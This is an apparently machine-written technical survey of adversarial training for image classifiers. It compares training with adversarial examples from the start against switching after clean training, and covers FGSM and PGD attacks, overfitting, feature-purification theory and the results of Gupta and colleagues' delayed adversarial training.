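# Adversarial training from the start or after clean training: schedules and hyper-parameter tuning

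## Adversarial training and the choices of schedule and tuning

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack program slightly alters each input in whatever direction most increases the model's error, and the model learns to give the right answer on the altered input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Researchers introduced the method at about the time they discovered that small input changes could fool models. It is still a leading defence, though Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe the computation it requires as a severe limitation for large models and datasets.

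Anyone who uses adversarial training has to make two practical choices on which the literature disagrees. The first is whether to use altered inputs from the first training step or only after the model has learned from ordinary data. The second is whether to tune the settings of the attack and of the adversarial phase together with the model's other settings or separately.

### Adversarial examples and how to make them

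An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a small limit to make a model err. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They shifted its pixel values by .007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the scale that the image classifier GoogLeNet uses. A person can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet went from classifying the image as "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with these figures.

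Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Each input changes only slightly, but the change in the output grows with the number of inputs.

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the objective. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

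$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization represents an attacker searching for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel by more than the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ (often 8/255). The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacker's images.

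For a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at reasonable cost, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\eta$ and looks at the gradient again before each one:

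$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit.

A toy input shows the difference. Take an image of two pixels with values 100 and 150, a limit of 8 and a step of 5, all in 255ths, and start from the clean image. Suppose the loss depends on the two changes as

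$$L = 1 + 0.06\,\delta_1 + 0.01\,\delta_2\,(2-\delta_1).$$

At the clean image the loss is 1.00 and the gradient is (0.06, 0.02). Both components are positive, so the first PGD step adds 5 to each pixel and reaches (105, 155), where the loss is 1.15. The gradient there is (0.01, −0.03), so the second step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, reaching (110, 150). The first pixel has now moved by 10, so clipping brings it back to 108, and the two steps end at (108, 150) with a loss of 1.48. FGSM uses only the first gradient and moves directly to (108, 158), where the loss is 1.00, the same as at the clean image. FGSM is exact on a linear model, where the signs of the gradient never change, but it can be inaccurate when the loss curves within the limit.

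Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD is good enough for the purpose. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

PGD needs a lot of computation, though. Each step takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to the pixels. The steps have to run one after another, and updating the weights then takes another forward and backward pass. A clean batch therefore takes one pair of passes, and a batch with $K$-step PGD takes $K+1$. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, accordingly count one epoch (one run through the training set) of FGSM training as two epochs of clean training. The measured slowdown is somewhat smaller than the count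 suggests. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, timed a large image network at 2.2 hours for clean training and 14.7 hours with ten-step PGD, a factor of 6.7 rather than 11.

### Schedules as one function of time

At that price it is natural to ask whether the attack has to run in every epoch. Most of the proposed schedules fit a notation that Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, use, in which the perturbation limit at epoch $t$ is a fraction of the target limit:

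$$\varepsilon(t) = \alpha(t)\cdot\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \alpha(t) \le 1.$$

The table shows the three basic shapes and the limits they produce in a 100-epoch run with a target of 8/255. The switch point $S$ and the ramp length $R$ are both 50 epochs.

| Schedule | α(t) | Limit at epochs 0, 25, 50, 75 (in 255ths) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 throughout | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Abrupt switch | 0 before epoch S, 1 from S on | 0, 0, 8, 8 |
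| Ramp | t/R up to epoch R, then 1 | 0, 4, 8, 8 |

With $S = 0$, the abrupt switch becomes the joint schedule, and Gupta and colleagues set up their comparison this way. Some schedules are hybrids, such as that of Ngnawé and colleagues, which stays at zero for a while and then increases.

Where $\alpha(t)$ is zero, the adversarial image equals the clean one and the attack need not run, so all the saving in computation comes from those epochs. An attack with a limit of 1/255 takes as much computation as one at the full limit, unless it also uses fewer PGD steps. Some methods vary only the number of steps. Curriculum adversarial training, described in the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021), begins with few PGD steps and adds more once the model performs well against the current attack. This increases the strength of the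 attack while the limit stays the same.

The function $\alpha(t)$ also leaves open what each batch contains. The earliest adversarial training mixed clean and adversarial examples in every batch, from start to finish. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

$$\lambda\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$, a first guess that they kept because it worked well enough. In time this is a joint schedule, since adversarial examples are present from the first step, and it should not pass for a staged one merely because clean images take part.

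*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) compared mixed and purely adversarial batches on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Under a 2,000-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 20.9% with mixed batches and 39.2% with purely adversarial ones. Xie and Yuille traced most of the gap to batch normalisation, a component that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the batch. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, which a mixed batch combines. When the network kept separate averages for the two kinds of image, mixed training reached 38.3%. The poor result for mixed batches is therefore little evidence about the value of clean training before an adversarial phase, where the two kinds of image never share a batch.

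### Three meanings of "joint"

"Joint training" can refer to any of three decisions, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the others.

The first choice is when to introduce adversarial examples, which $\alpha(t)$ controls. A joint schedule uses them throughout training, while a staged schedule adds them only after a phase of clean training.

When adversarial training follows clean training, the two phases can use the same or different values for the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the momentum (how much of the previous updates carries over) and the batch size.

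Finally, a joint search chooses the settings of both phases and of the attack together, and it may still choose the same learning rate for both phases. A team that tunes the clean phase, freezes the result and then tunes the adversarial phase has separate settings but has not done a joint search.

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) shows how much the search grows when the clean and adversarial phases are tuned separately. If the two phases have $C$ settings in common, allowing different values in each raises the number of settings to tune from $C$ to $2C$. The paper's grid had two candidate values each for learning rate, momentum and batch size, giving 8 combinations. With 2 attack step sizes, 5 values for the share of training given to the adversarial phase and 4 for the share of adversarial examples in each batch, the total was 320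 configurations. Letting learning rate, momentum and batch size differ between phases multiplies that by 8, to 2,560. Because the grid includes both the timing of the switch and the batch mixture, a joint search can also choose the schedule.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so a reported figure can't be interpreted unless the attack is named. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

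More steps do not always make a PGD attack stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed two features of ordinary PGD for inflated results. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice can leave the search stuck. The gradient of the usual loss also vanishes when the model is extremely confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

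Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, excluding those with random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, it fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. But three points is more than some of the differences between schedules, and PGD may overestimate robust accuracy more for one schedule than for another. A small advantage that appears only under ten- or twenty-step PGD is therefore weak evidence that one schedule is better.

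Two kinds of failure during training further complicate comparisons. One is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls late in adversarial training while the training loss keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, saw it on CIFAR-10 soon after the first cut in the learning rate. The share of test images misclassified under attack fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint recovered the lost accuracy, and none of the other remedies they tried did significantly better on its own. The effect is stronger at larger perturbation limits and relatively mild at 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

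A staged schedule has fewer adversarial epochs than adversarial training from the start of the same total length, so it may look better at the final epoch only because it had less time to overfit. Comparing best checkpoints removes most of that advantage.

Catastrophic overfitting is a different and much faster failure, typical of one-step training. In one FGSM run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% at around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss had become so curved around each image that a single full-size step no longer produced a harmful perturbation, much as in the two-pixel example. Wong and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, found that a random starting point prevents it, but only with a suitable step size. Their model reached 46.06% accuracy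 under PGD when trained with a step of 10/255, but 0.00% with a step of 16/255.

Researchers still dispute the cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that randomness helps only because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and they got nearly the same robustness from a smaller step with no randomness. Teymourian and colleagues put more weight on variety. Their FGSM-trained model did well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others, including sizes smaller than the one used in training, and they conclude that a fixed size is part of the problem. If they are right, varying the perturbation limit during training could help separately from any benefit of starting with clean training.

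### Why the order might matter

The simplest argument for clean training first is speed. Gupta and colleagues report training up to 2.5 times faster. They also argue that early adversarial examples are mostly wasted, because an attack exploits the model's current weaknesses and a model a few epochs old has little in common with the finished one. When they tested a fully trained network on adversarial images made against its early versions, it handled them almost as well as clean images.

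Clean training may also be easier to optimise. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD from the start could end up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks learned the task from clean data. Ngnawé and colleagues found a milder problem in pretrained models, where training on adversarial examples from the first epoch delayed learning of the new task, in some cases by tens of epochs.

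The main worry about starting with clean training is what the model learns from clean data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites work by Tsipras and colleagues in which PGD-trained models tended to use only features strongly correlated with the correct label. Clean training rewards any pattern that helps, including weakly correlated ones that an attacker can erase or reverse with a small change. A later adversarial phase then has to undo part of what the model has learned, and may not be able to if it starts too late. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, switching after the learning rate had dropped lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

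## Theory: what clean training leaves for adversarial training to change

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved for a small network on artificial data that clean training learns nearly everything a robust network needs but leaves a small fault in each neuron. In this setting, a later adversarial phase removes the fault and changes little else.

### Feature purification

The artificial inputs each combine a few patterns from a large dictionary:

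$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of $M$ are the patterns, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The vector $z$ holds the strength of each pattern, and $\xi$ is random noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with sizes between $1/\sqrt{k}$ and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum, $y = \operatorname{sign}(\langle w^*, z\rangle)$, with weights of similar size. Researchers often use this "sparse coding" model as a simplified description of images, text and speech.

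The network has one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron compares the input with its weight vector $w_i$ and passes on only the part of the response that exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \big[\operatorname{ReLU}(\langle w_i, x\rangle - b) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-\langle w_i, x\rangle - b)\big],$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Robustness in this model depends on the threshold. A linear classifier adds up all $d$ patterns, so an attacker can change each one slightly and flip the answer with a perturbation of length around $1/\sqrt{d}$. (Length here is Euclidean, though Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a version for per-pixel limits.) If each neuron matches exactly one pattern, small changes to absent patterns stay below the threshold and have no effect. The attacker can then use only the $k$ patterns that are present, and the network withstands perturbations of length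 up to nearly $1/\sqrt{k}$.

Clean training comes close to finding this network. Some neurons start out, by chance, slightly closer to one pattern than to the others, and gradient descent enlarges that lead until the pattern dominates the neuron. Accuracy is still around 50% at that point. Then the loss begins to fall, and each update also adds a little of the direction $Mw^* = \sum_j w^*_j M_j$, which contains every pattern at once. It does so because this direction correlates with the label on average, even where a classifier built on it alone would fail. A neuron that has settled on pattern $j$ ends up as

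$$w_i \approx \alpha\Big(M_j + \Theta\big(\tfrac{k}{d}\big)\sum_{j' \neq j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an overall scale and $\Theta(k/d)$ means $k/d$ up to a constant factor. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum over the other patterns a dense mixture.

They state their main theorems for $k = d^{0.36}$, which is about 27 when $d = 10{,}000$. Ignoring constants, the mixture responds to a clean input at about $k/d \approx 0.003$ per unit of the input's length, because the input contains only a few of the patterns. A perturbation along the mixture matches all 10,000 patterns and produces a response of about $k/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.3$ per unit of length, a hundred times as much. Gradient descent on clean data therefore gets almost no signal to remove the mixture, but an attacker can exploit it.

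By the same rough arithmetic, a perturbation of length $1/\sqrt{k} \approx 0.19$ is enough to flip the answer. It changes each neuron's response by only about 0.05, but it pushes the neurons for all 27 present patterns in the same direction, so the changes add up to about 1.4, against a clean output of about 1. The margin is thin, and on this scaling it grows only as $d^{0.04}$. The theorems hold as $d$ becomes very large, so they don't predict much about a network of any particular size.

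The theorem on clean training holds for any stopping time from about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps to vastly more, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Throughout that range, the clean error is close to zero and the robust error is close to 100%. The robust error would stay high even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause. The perturbation that fools the network depends only on the data and the label, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

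The theorem on adversarial training covers about $k^2/\eta$ further training steps from such a clean-trained network. Training against almost any attack makes the network robust to that attack, and training against a one-step attack that follows the gradient makes it robust to every perturbation of the same size. The weights change by a vanishing fraction of their total size, which is why the process is called "purification".

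Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in real image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-34, froze its lower layers, reset the rest to random weights, and trained those first on clean and then on adversarial examples. Most neurons pointed in similar directions after the clean phase and after the adversarial phase, but in very different directions from their random start. Robust accuracy after the clean phase was 0%, even though the frozen lower layers were robust. They stopped the adversarial phase once accuracy matched the original network's, because neurons could drift or even swap places with longer training, so the size of the measured change depends partly on when they stopped.

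### What the theorems imply for a schedule

The proof shows that a staged schedule can work, but not that it is better than a joint one, and Allen-Zhu and Li do not claim that it is. They assumed a clean start largely for convenience, because two networks trained separately from random weights can compute the same function with quite different neurons, which makes it hard to tell what adversarial training changed. They expect that adversarial training from random weights would avoid learning the mixtures in the first place, but they have no theorem for this. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the two starting points gave nearly the same accuracy.

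Going by the step counts, the adversarial phase could be short. For $d = 10{,}000$, $d^{1.01}$ is about 11,000 and $k^2$ is about 760, so at equal learning rates the adversarial phase would need roughly 7% as many updates as the clean phase. Its length also does not depend on how long the clean phase lasted. The experiments of Gupta and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since they lost accuracy when they switched after the learning rate had dropped. The proof does not cover that case because it keeps the learning rate fixed.

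It also leaves out catastrophic overfitting, although its strongest guarantee is for training against a one-step attack.

The theory is clearer about schedules that end with clean training. Allen-Zhu and Li note that even a network that began with perfect single-pattern neurons would accumulate mixtures under further clean training. On this account, training has to end with adversarial examples, unless the later clean training doesn't change the hidden neurons.

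In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) analysed adversarial training from random weights. In their data, each input has one patch that carries the label (the signal) and several patches of noise. The attack can shrink the signal almost to nothing but can't change the noise. The network starts by learning the signal, but learning soon stalls because so little of the signal survives the attack. The network then memorises the noise in individual training examples. It finishes with almost no errors on clean test data or attacked training data, but it is wrong at least about half the time on attacked test data.

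Li and Li did not analyse a clean start, which might fail in the same way, so their result does not show that the joint schedule is worse. Their attack is nearly as large as the signal, and their training set is small enough to memorise, while Allen-Zhu and Li assume a smaller attack and plenty of data. These differences alone could explain the opposite outcomes.

### Robust pretraining

The hidden neurons often do stay fixed after pretraining, since users may adapt only the last layer or two to a new task. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, using nearly the same data model. They examined the best solutions a network could reach, but not how training reaches them.

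Many networks come close to the lowest clean loss, including networks whose neurons each mix several patterns. A network comes close to the lowest adversarial loss only if almost every neuron responds to a single pattern, because a mixed neuron switches on when any one of its patterns is present and then also lets through an attacker's changes to the absent ones. If each neuron mixes up to $m$ patterns, the attacker can reach up to about $mk$ patterns instead of only the $k$ that are present, and the extra loss grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{mk}$.

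Because this result concerns the optimum, any schedule that reaches the lowest adversarial loss ends with purified neurons. The proof does not show which schedule reaches that loss most easily.

Xing and colleagues extended the argument to contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to tell whether two inputs are views of the same object. Clean training again leaves neurons mixed, and adversarial training purifies them. Nearly all the effect comes from pairs that show different objects, because attacks on matching pairs hardly change the loss.

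They also show that if pretraining purifies the neurons perfectly, clean training on the new task is enough for good robustness. Here adversarial examples come first and clean examples last, the reverse of a staged schedule. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose warning about later clean training concerns hidden weights that can still change. However, a real pretrained network will meet the condition of perfect purification only approximately.

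### How early the features settle

Another group of studies measured when real networks stop learning new features. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel,

$$K_t(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_t(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f_t(x'),$$

which measures how much a weight update made for image $x'$ changes the output for image $x$ at time $t$. While the kernel stays constant, the network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features. When the kernel changes, the features are changing too. If the early epochs fixed the features for good, the kind of image used in those epochs would matter a great deal.

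Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found evidence both for and against a clean start. In very wide networks, the features that gradient descent fits first tend to be the robust ones, even on clean data. That favours a clean start, since a short clean phase would mostly teach useful features. But a classifier that kept only the robust features of a clean-trained kernel did not perform well, so those features alone are not enough. And when Tsilivis and Kempe trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a limit of 8/255, the kernel moved further than in clean training and settled within a few epochs, much earlier than it did on clean images. A staged schedule would replace those early adversarial epochs with clean ones.

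In the same year, Loo, Hasani and colleagues tracked how a network's neural tangent kernel changes when training switches from clean to adversarial images (*Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, using clean images, adversarial images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, or clean images for 50 epochs and then adversarial ones for 50. Clean and adversarial training settled on different kernels, each within about 30 epochs. In the switched runs, the kernel began to change again at epoch 50, but much less than it had at the start of training. Loo and colleagues infer that the clean-trained kernel is closer to the adversarial one than to the kernel at random initialization, which fits the idea that adversarial training only has to adjust what clean training has learned.

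They then froze the features and trained a linear model on top of them. The table gives the linear model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Ordinary adversarial training reached 51.77%.

| Source of the frozen features | Linear model trained on clean images | Linear model trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00% | 6.27% |
| 100 clean epochs | 41.41% | 76.15% |
| 100 adversarial epochs | 55.46% | 57.50% |

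The 76.15% result would be strong evidence for clean training first if it held up under stronger attacks, which no one has yet tried. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network may benefit from learning the broad structure of the task before the local detail, or that training only a linear model avoids some of the instability of adversarial training. They also warn that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against these linearised ones. PGD may be failing to find perturbations that exist. The 41.41% result gives reason to suspect this, because that model never saw an adversarial example and the network that supplied its features had essentially no robust accuracy.

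Loo and colleagues also tested clean training after adversarial training. They trained a network adversarially for 10 epochs, then continued on clean images. Robust accuracy was 62.09% with the features frozen but 44.39% when all the weights were trained at a learning rate of 0.01. The same doubt about PGD applies to the frozen figure, but the gap is in the direction that the purification theory predicts.

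Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 over 200 epochs of training, with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, barely changed until epoch 100, and then changed sharply after the cut. They report that clean and adversarial training led to the same kernel in the early phase and to very different kernels only after the learning rate fell. They conclude that adversarial examples matter mostly in the last phase and that clean images can replace them earlier.

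This conflicts with Loo and colleagues, who saw two distinct kernels within 30 epochs. The perturbation limit probably does not explain the difference, because Li and colleagues used 8/255, and Loo and colleagues found that a larger limit makes the two kernels slightly more different. The choice of images may matter more, because Li and colleagues found clear differences between training methods when they computed the kernel on adversarial images. Two networks can have similar kernels on clean images and still treat perturbed ones differently. Both studies support the observation that features can move again late in training, but the claim that the early phases are interchangeable is less well supported.

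### Features that adversarial training may miss

In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) make a more direct case for starting with clean training. They argue that adversarial training can fail to learn some useful features at all, which would help explain why it lowers clean accuracy.

Suppose a network can recognise cars by their wheels or by their headlights. Both are visible in 60% of car pictures, only the wheels in 20%, and only the headlights in 20%. The network happens to learn wheels first. In clean training, learning headlights as well always helps, because the network then gets the headlights-only pictures right. In adversarial training it also has a drawback, because a newly learned headlight feature still contains a large dense mixture. An attacker can exploit that mixture in the pictures that show both features, which the network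 had been classifying by their wheels.

Let $\mu$ be the share of pictures with only one feature, and let $a$ and $b$ be the strength of the attack through the wheel and headlight features. In the model of Zhou and Pei, learning headlights fails to reduce robust error when

$$(1-\mu)\left[\frac{e}{e+e^{a}} - \frac{e^2}{e^2+e^{a+b}}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{e}{e+e^{b}}.$$

The left side is the harm on pictures with both features and the right side is the gain on headlights-only pictures. Their example has $\mu = 0.4$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 2.4$. The harm is then 0.19 and the gain 0.04, so robust error rises by about 0.15. (Their printed calculation has 2.9 in place of $a + b = 3.3$, which makes the rise smaller but does not reverse it.)

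The result depends heavily on $b$. If adversarial training had already purified the headlight feature as well as the wheel feature, so that $b$ was also 0.9, learning headlights would lower robust error by 0.12. Learning them lowers robust error when $b$ is below about 1.5 and raises it when $b$ is higher. Headlights therefore help eventually, but adversarial training from the start must first go through a stage in which they increase robust error. Clean training has no such barrier, so a staged schedule would begin its adversarial phase with both features already learned.

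Just after clean training, both features are unpurified. Setting $a = b = 2.4$ in the same formula gives a robust error about 0.04 higher with both features than with one, so adversarial training could discard the headlights feature instead of purifying it. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem suggests that adversarial training would purify the feature, but the theorem applies to different data.

The argument also depends on constants that Zhou and Pei chose for illustration and did not measure in any network. They assume that the network never classifies a picture by memorising its noise, but in Li and Li's model the network does this. They also borrow Allen-Zhu and Li's formula for the dense mixture but take $k$ to be the number of classes, whereas in the original it is the number of patterns present in an input.

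Zhou and Pei built a training method on this idea. It copies the weights of a clean-trained network, then trains on adversarial examples with softened predictions from the clean network as labels. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 83.45% clean accuracy and 56.80% robust accuracy under PGD. Without the copied weights, it reached 82.50% and 55.72%. Copying the weights therefore added about one percentage point to each measure, though both versions used the clean network's predictions. Zhou and Pei did not report this comparison under AutoAttack, and a one-point difference under PGD alone is too small to confirm that the clean start preserved features that adversarial training would have missed.

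## Experiments that switch from clean to adversarial examples partway

Researchers first delayed adversarial examples largely for convenience. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet for about 150,000 updates and introduced adversarial examples after 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of them. From then on, half the images in each batch were adversarial. Each had a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for a clean image, so adversarial images had about 23% of the total weight in the loss.

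Delaying the switch to adversarial examples changed final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4 points. A delay of 10,000 updates made no significant difference, and Kurakin and colleagues adopted it so that they could start many experiments from the same partly trained network.

These results apply only to one-step attacks. At a limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 74.5% of one-step adversarial images correctly. When the attack repeated the same kind of step several times, its accuracy was only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a clean-trained network. With so little robustness to multi-step attacks, the experiment can't show whether delaying adversarial training would reduce that robustness.

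### Delayed adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues ran the fullest early comparison with PGD in 2020. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a large image network, on CIFAR-10 with a joint schedule of 155 epochs, then tested the finished network on adversarial images made against its earlier weights. Images made against weights from before around epoch 100 were almost harmless to the finished network. At that point, the first cut in the learning rate stopped the weights from moving far.

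The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack made against one network often fails on another for reasons unrelated to how long either has trained. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues attacked their staged network with images made against other, fully trained networks. Its accuracy was 87.9% on clean images, 86.7% on images made against a clean-trained network, and 69.4% on images made against a jointly trained one. So images made against a fully trained network can also do little harm to another network. The early adversarial examples may also have been harmless to the finished network partly because it had trained on them.

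The better evidence comes from leaving those examples out. Delayed adversarial training, as Gupta and colleagues call their method, is an abrupt switch. The user either fixes the switch point $S$ in advance or leaves it to an automatic rule that watches the clean training loss. If $L_i$ is the loss in epoch $i$ and $\bar L$ is the average over the previous $W$ epochs, the switch happens when

$$|L_i - \bar L| \le \frac{D}{100}\,\bar L.$$

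As a made-up example, suppose $W = 5$ and $D = 5$. If the last five losses were 0.50, 0.40, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.25, their average is 0.352. A new loss of 0.23 is 35% below that, so clean training continues. If the last five were 0.105, 0.103, 0.102, 0.101 and 0.100, a new loss of 0.099 is 3% below the average, which is less than 5%, so training switches to adversarial examples. Gupta and colleagues tuned $W$ and $D$ empirically, so the rule has two settings to tune instead of one.

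The CIFAR networks used the same learning-rate schedule, momentum and batch size whether or not there was a switch. In the table of results, robust accuracy is measured under ten-step PGD at 8/255, except on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where PGD used 40 steps and a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the result for the joint schedule first and the staged one second.

| Dataset and network | Stopping | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Hours |
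|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Full run | 48.5%, 49.7% | 86.8%, 87.9% | 14.7, 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Early | 49.2%, 53.6% | 87.1%, 87.9% | 10.9, 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Full run | 41.0%, 41.1% | 75.2%, 74.4% | 6.8, 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Early | 42.3%, 41.6% | 73.2%, 72.2% | 5.0, 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Full run | 37.0%, 40.4% | 73.8%, 72.8% | 2.5, 1.6 |
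| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Early | 40.6%, 41.1% | 71.0%, 69.9% | 1.9, 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Full run | 15.2%, 15.2% | 44.2%, 46.6% | 6.9, 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Full run | 14.2%, 14.2% | 44.7%, 46.7% | 2.6, 1.4 |
| MNIST, small network | Full run | 91.4%, 91.9% | 98.2%, 98.2% | 2.2, 1.9 |

Switching partway consistently saves a lot of time on the CIFAR datasets, but in most comparisons neither method is clearly more accurate. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at around 50% accuracy a difference between two networks has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points from the choice of test images alone. Variation between training runs adds to this. The 1.2-point gain for the full WideResNet run is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. The only gains in robust accuracy clearly larger than this are 4.4 points for the WideResNet with early stopping and 3.4 points for the full ResNet-18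 run. Gupta and colleagues repeated the WideResNet comparison from several random starting weights and saw similar curves, but did not give a spread for the figures in the table.

The staged networks were also more accurate under attacks that differed from the one used in training. With 100 PGD steps instead of ten, the early-stopped WideResNet still led by 51.2% to 47.4%. The largest gap was on MNIST, where raising the perturbation limit from 0.3 to 0.36 cut accuracy to 13.4% for the joint network but only to 62.2% for the staged one. The two had been nearly equal at 0.3, so a test with another kind of attack would help show whether the staged network is really that much stronger or PGD just works less well on it.

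### When the switch happened

The training times show roughly when the WideResNet switched. With 2.2 hours for an all-clean run, 14.7 for an all-adversarial one and a constant time for each kind of epoch, a staged run of 7.8 hours satisfies

$$2.2\cdot\frac{S}{155} + 14.7\cdot\frac{155-S}{155} = 7.8,$$

which gives

$$S = 155\cdot\frac{14.7-7.8}{14.7-2.2} \approx 86.$$

The same calculation for ResNet-50, with 1.1 hours for clean training, puts the switch at epoch 84. The model therefore trained on clean images for about 55% of the run, and the first adversarial epochs came about 14 epochs before the learning rate dropped. Waiting until the drop at epoch 100 would have raised the saving only from 47% to about 55%, so there was little reason to switch later.

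By the same calculation, the early-stopped joint WideResNet run ended at about epoch 115 and the staged one at about epoch 116, after some 30 adversarial epochs. Both stopped at nearly the same point after the learning-rate cut, so stopping time does not explain the accuracy gap between them.

Gupta and colleagues also tried a schedule with about half as many epochs, to check that the result did not depend on the original schedule. With the shorter schedule, the joint WideResNet took 9.5 hours to train and the staged one took 6.8, and the staged network was almost 2 points more robust.

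### How much robust overfitting explains

Robust overfitting could account for much of the staged schedule's advantage. Gupta and colleagues' joint WideResNet ended at 48.5%, almost the same as Rice and colleagues' overfitted CIFAR-10 network, which had peaked at 56.8%. On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, Rice and colleagues saw a 22.8-point fall.

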